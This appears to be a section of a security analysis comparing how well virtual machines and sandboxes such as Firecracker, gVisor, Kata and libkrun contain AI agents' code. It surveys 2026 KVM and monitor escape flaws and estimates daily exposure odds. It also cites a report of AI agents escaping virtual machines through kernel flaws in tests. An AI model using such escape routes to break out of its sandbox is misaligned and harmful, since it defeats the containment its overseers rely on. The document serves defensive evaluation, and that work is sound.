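Januscape (CVE-2026-53359) is a use-after-free in the KVM code that tracks a guest's memory, and it had been there since 2010. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* says an attacker with root in the guest could run code as root on the host if the host allowed nested virtualization, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) says the published code only crashed the host, though some reports claimed that a full exploit existed. Google paid a $250,000 reward for the bug (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability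 allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026), nearly three times what it paid for Bad Epoll.

Stable kernels had the fix on 4 July 2026, two days before the flaw became public, but distributions were slower. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned at disclosure that every version of Talos Linux was still vulnerable, and Arnold listed fixes for all Ubuntu releases as pending on 11 July. The University of Wisconsin's *Cybersecurity Announcement* reported no known real-world attacks.

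Some agent sandboxes would have met both conditions. arrakis runs programs as root by default, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that these programs could use nested virtualization. On a vulnerable host, a program in arrakis could have tried Januscape without first breaking anything else. Most projects don't need nested virtualization, and turning it off blocks the attack.

Hyunwoo Kim, who also reported Dirty Frag, found Januscape and two similar flaws, ITScape and Zapscape. ITScape, disclosed in June, was the first guest-to-host escape from KVM on ARM processors, according to nobell.fr. Zapscape affected KVM on PC processors from 2020 to July 2026. The demonstration in *Zapscape* gained root on an emulated host, and Kim says adapting it to a real cloud would not be difficult. The attack requires control of the guest's kernel, which an attacker without root could get through an ordinary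 kernel flaw like Dirty Frag as the first step in escaping the virtual machine. Kim expects more KVM flaws to follow.

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) was a flaw in the host's networking code, which handles packets from guests, so turning off nested virtualization should not have helped. In August 2026 the hosting company Vercel offered $1 million in prizes for breaking its sandbox, which runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo reports finding the flaw within three days. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the researchers read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes but ran code on a host only in the laboratory. In November, Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* described gaining root on a Firecracker host in the researchers' own set-up.

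The monitors also had flaws. One of Firecracker's two escape-class flaws, CVE-2026-5747, lets a guest write outside the memory meant for a virtual device. The other, CVE-2026-1386, could make the helper that sets up Firecracker's confinement overwrite a file on the host. Cloud Hypervisor's flaw, CVE-2026-45782, is a use-after-free in its virtual disk. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov wrote, none of the three had a published exploit that reached the host.

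File sharing is a particular weakness in sandboxes for coding agents, because the agents need access to the project folder. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes on macOS that let a guest leave the shared folder and read or change other files on the host. Kata Containers, which runs containers inside small virtual machines, had a flaw in one file-sharing set-up that let an attacker with root in the guest gain root on the host, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026). Even without such a flaw, a trusted program on the host may run something the agent wrote to the shared folder, as in most of Pillar's findings.

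gVisor also lost its clean record after the study. stack.watch's *Google Gvisor* lists two flaws from the autumn of 2026. CVE-2026-96812 gave root on the host, but only if the attacker could supply the container image and the host had CUSE, a feature that lets programs act as device drivers. CVE-2026-95702 is closer to what a malicious test could use, because it needed only the ordinary privileges of a container. It let the attacker run code in the Sentry, which would still leave them needing a flaw in the host's kernel.

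### Few flaws, or few people looking?

libkrun has no published CVEs at all, and it would be a mistake to call it the safest of the five. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public automated testing of its code and no academic study of it. Its flaws may simply be unknown. gVisor's two years without an escape-class flaw mean more, because Google runs an automated tester against it continuously and publishes the results.

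The record also changed quickly once people looked harder. All three escape-class flaws in Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor date from 2026. Anthropic reported one of Firecracker's, according to Edera, and a member of the Qubes OS security team found Cloud Hypervisor's in a manual audit. Cloud Hypervisor already had an automated test for its virtual disk code, but the project only checked that it compiled and never ran it continuously. Vercel's prize led to the discovery of PwnEscape within days. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents escaped virtual machines through kernel flaws, with Firecracker providing some containment.

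But a lack of searching can't explain the whole difference. Firecracker has about 85,000 lines of code, while the Linux kernel has more than 40 million. Sandboxed code can't reach most of the kernel, but the part it can reach is still far larger than Firecracker. Firecracker is also written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. There seems to be no public search of Firecracker or gVisor comparable to OpenAI's automated run on the kernel. Such a search would settle this question better than any count of CVEs.

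### How much of the difference survives

A fairer comparison uses exploits from the same year. Thirteen Linux flaws had working exploits by late 2026. If 40% of those exploits worked from Codex's sandbox, about five did. Researchers demonstrated three escapes, Januscape, Zapscape and PwnEscape, from virtual machines on PC processors. Only PwnEscape applies if nested virtualization is off. Counting all three gives attackers the benefit of the doubt, because the public code for Januscape only crashes the host and the Zapscape demonstration ran on an emulated host.

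Using the same formula and 22-day exposure window, five exploits a year give about a 27% chance that a public exploit works on a given day, while one to three give a 6% to 17% chance. The earlier estimate of 38% for Codex assumed a fuller count of exploits. gVisor's figure for 2026 would be close to zero, since neither of its new flaws alone would normally let a confined test run take over the host.

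A virtual machine's advantage also depends on updates. If one usable escape appears each year and a system takes 180 days to install the fix, the system has a 39% chance of being exposed on any given day. That is worse than the chance for Codex's sandbox on a machine with a 22-day window. The fixes for Januscape and PwnEscape go into the host's kernel, so a developer who runs an agent in a virtual machine on a laptop has to keep that kernel up to date as well as the monitor.
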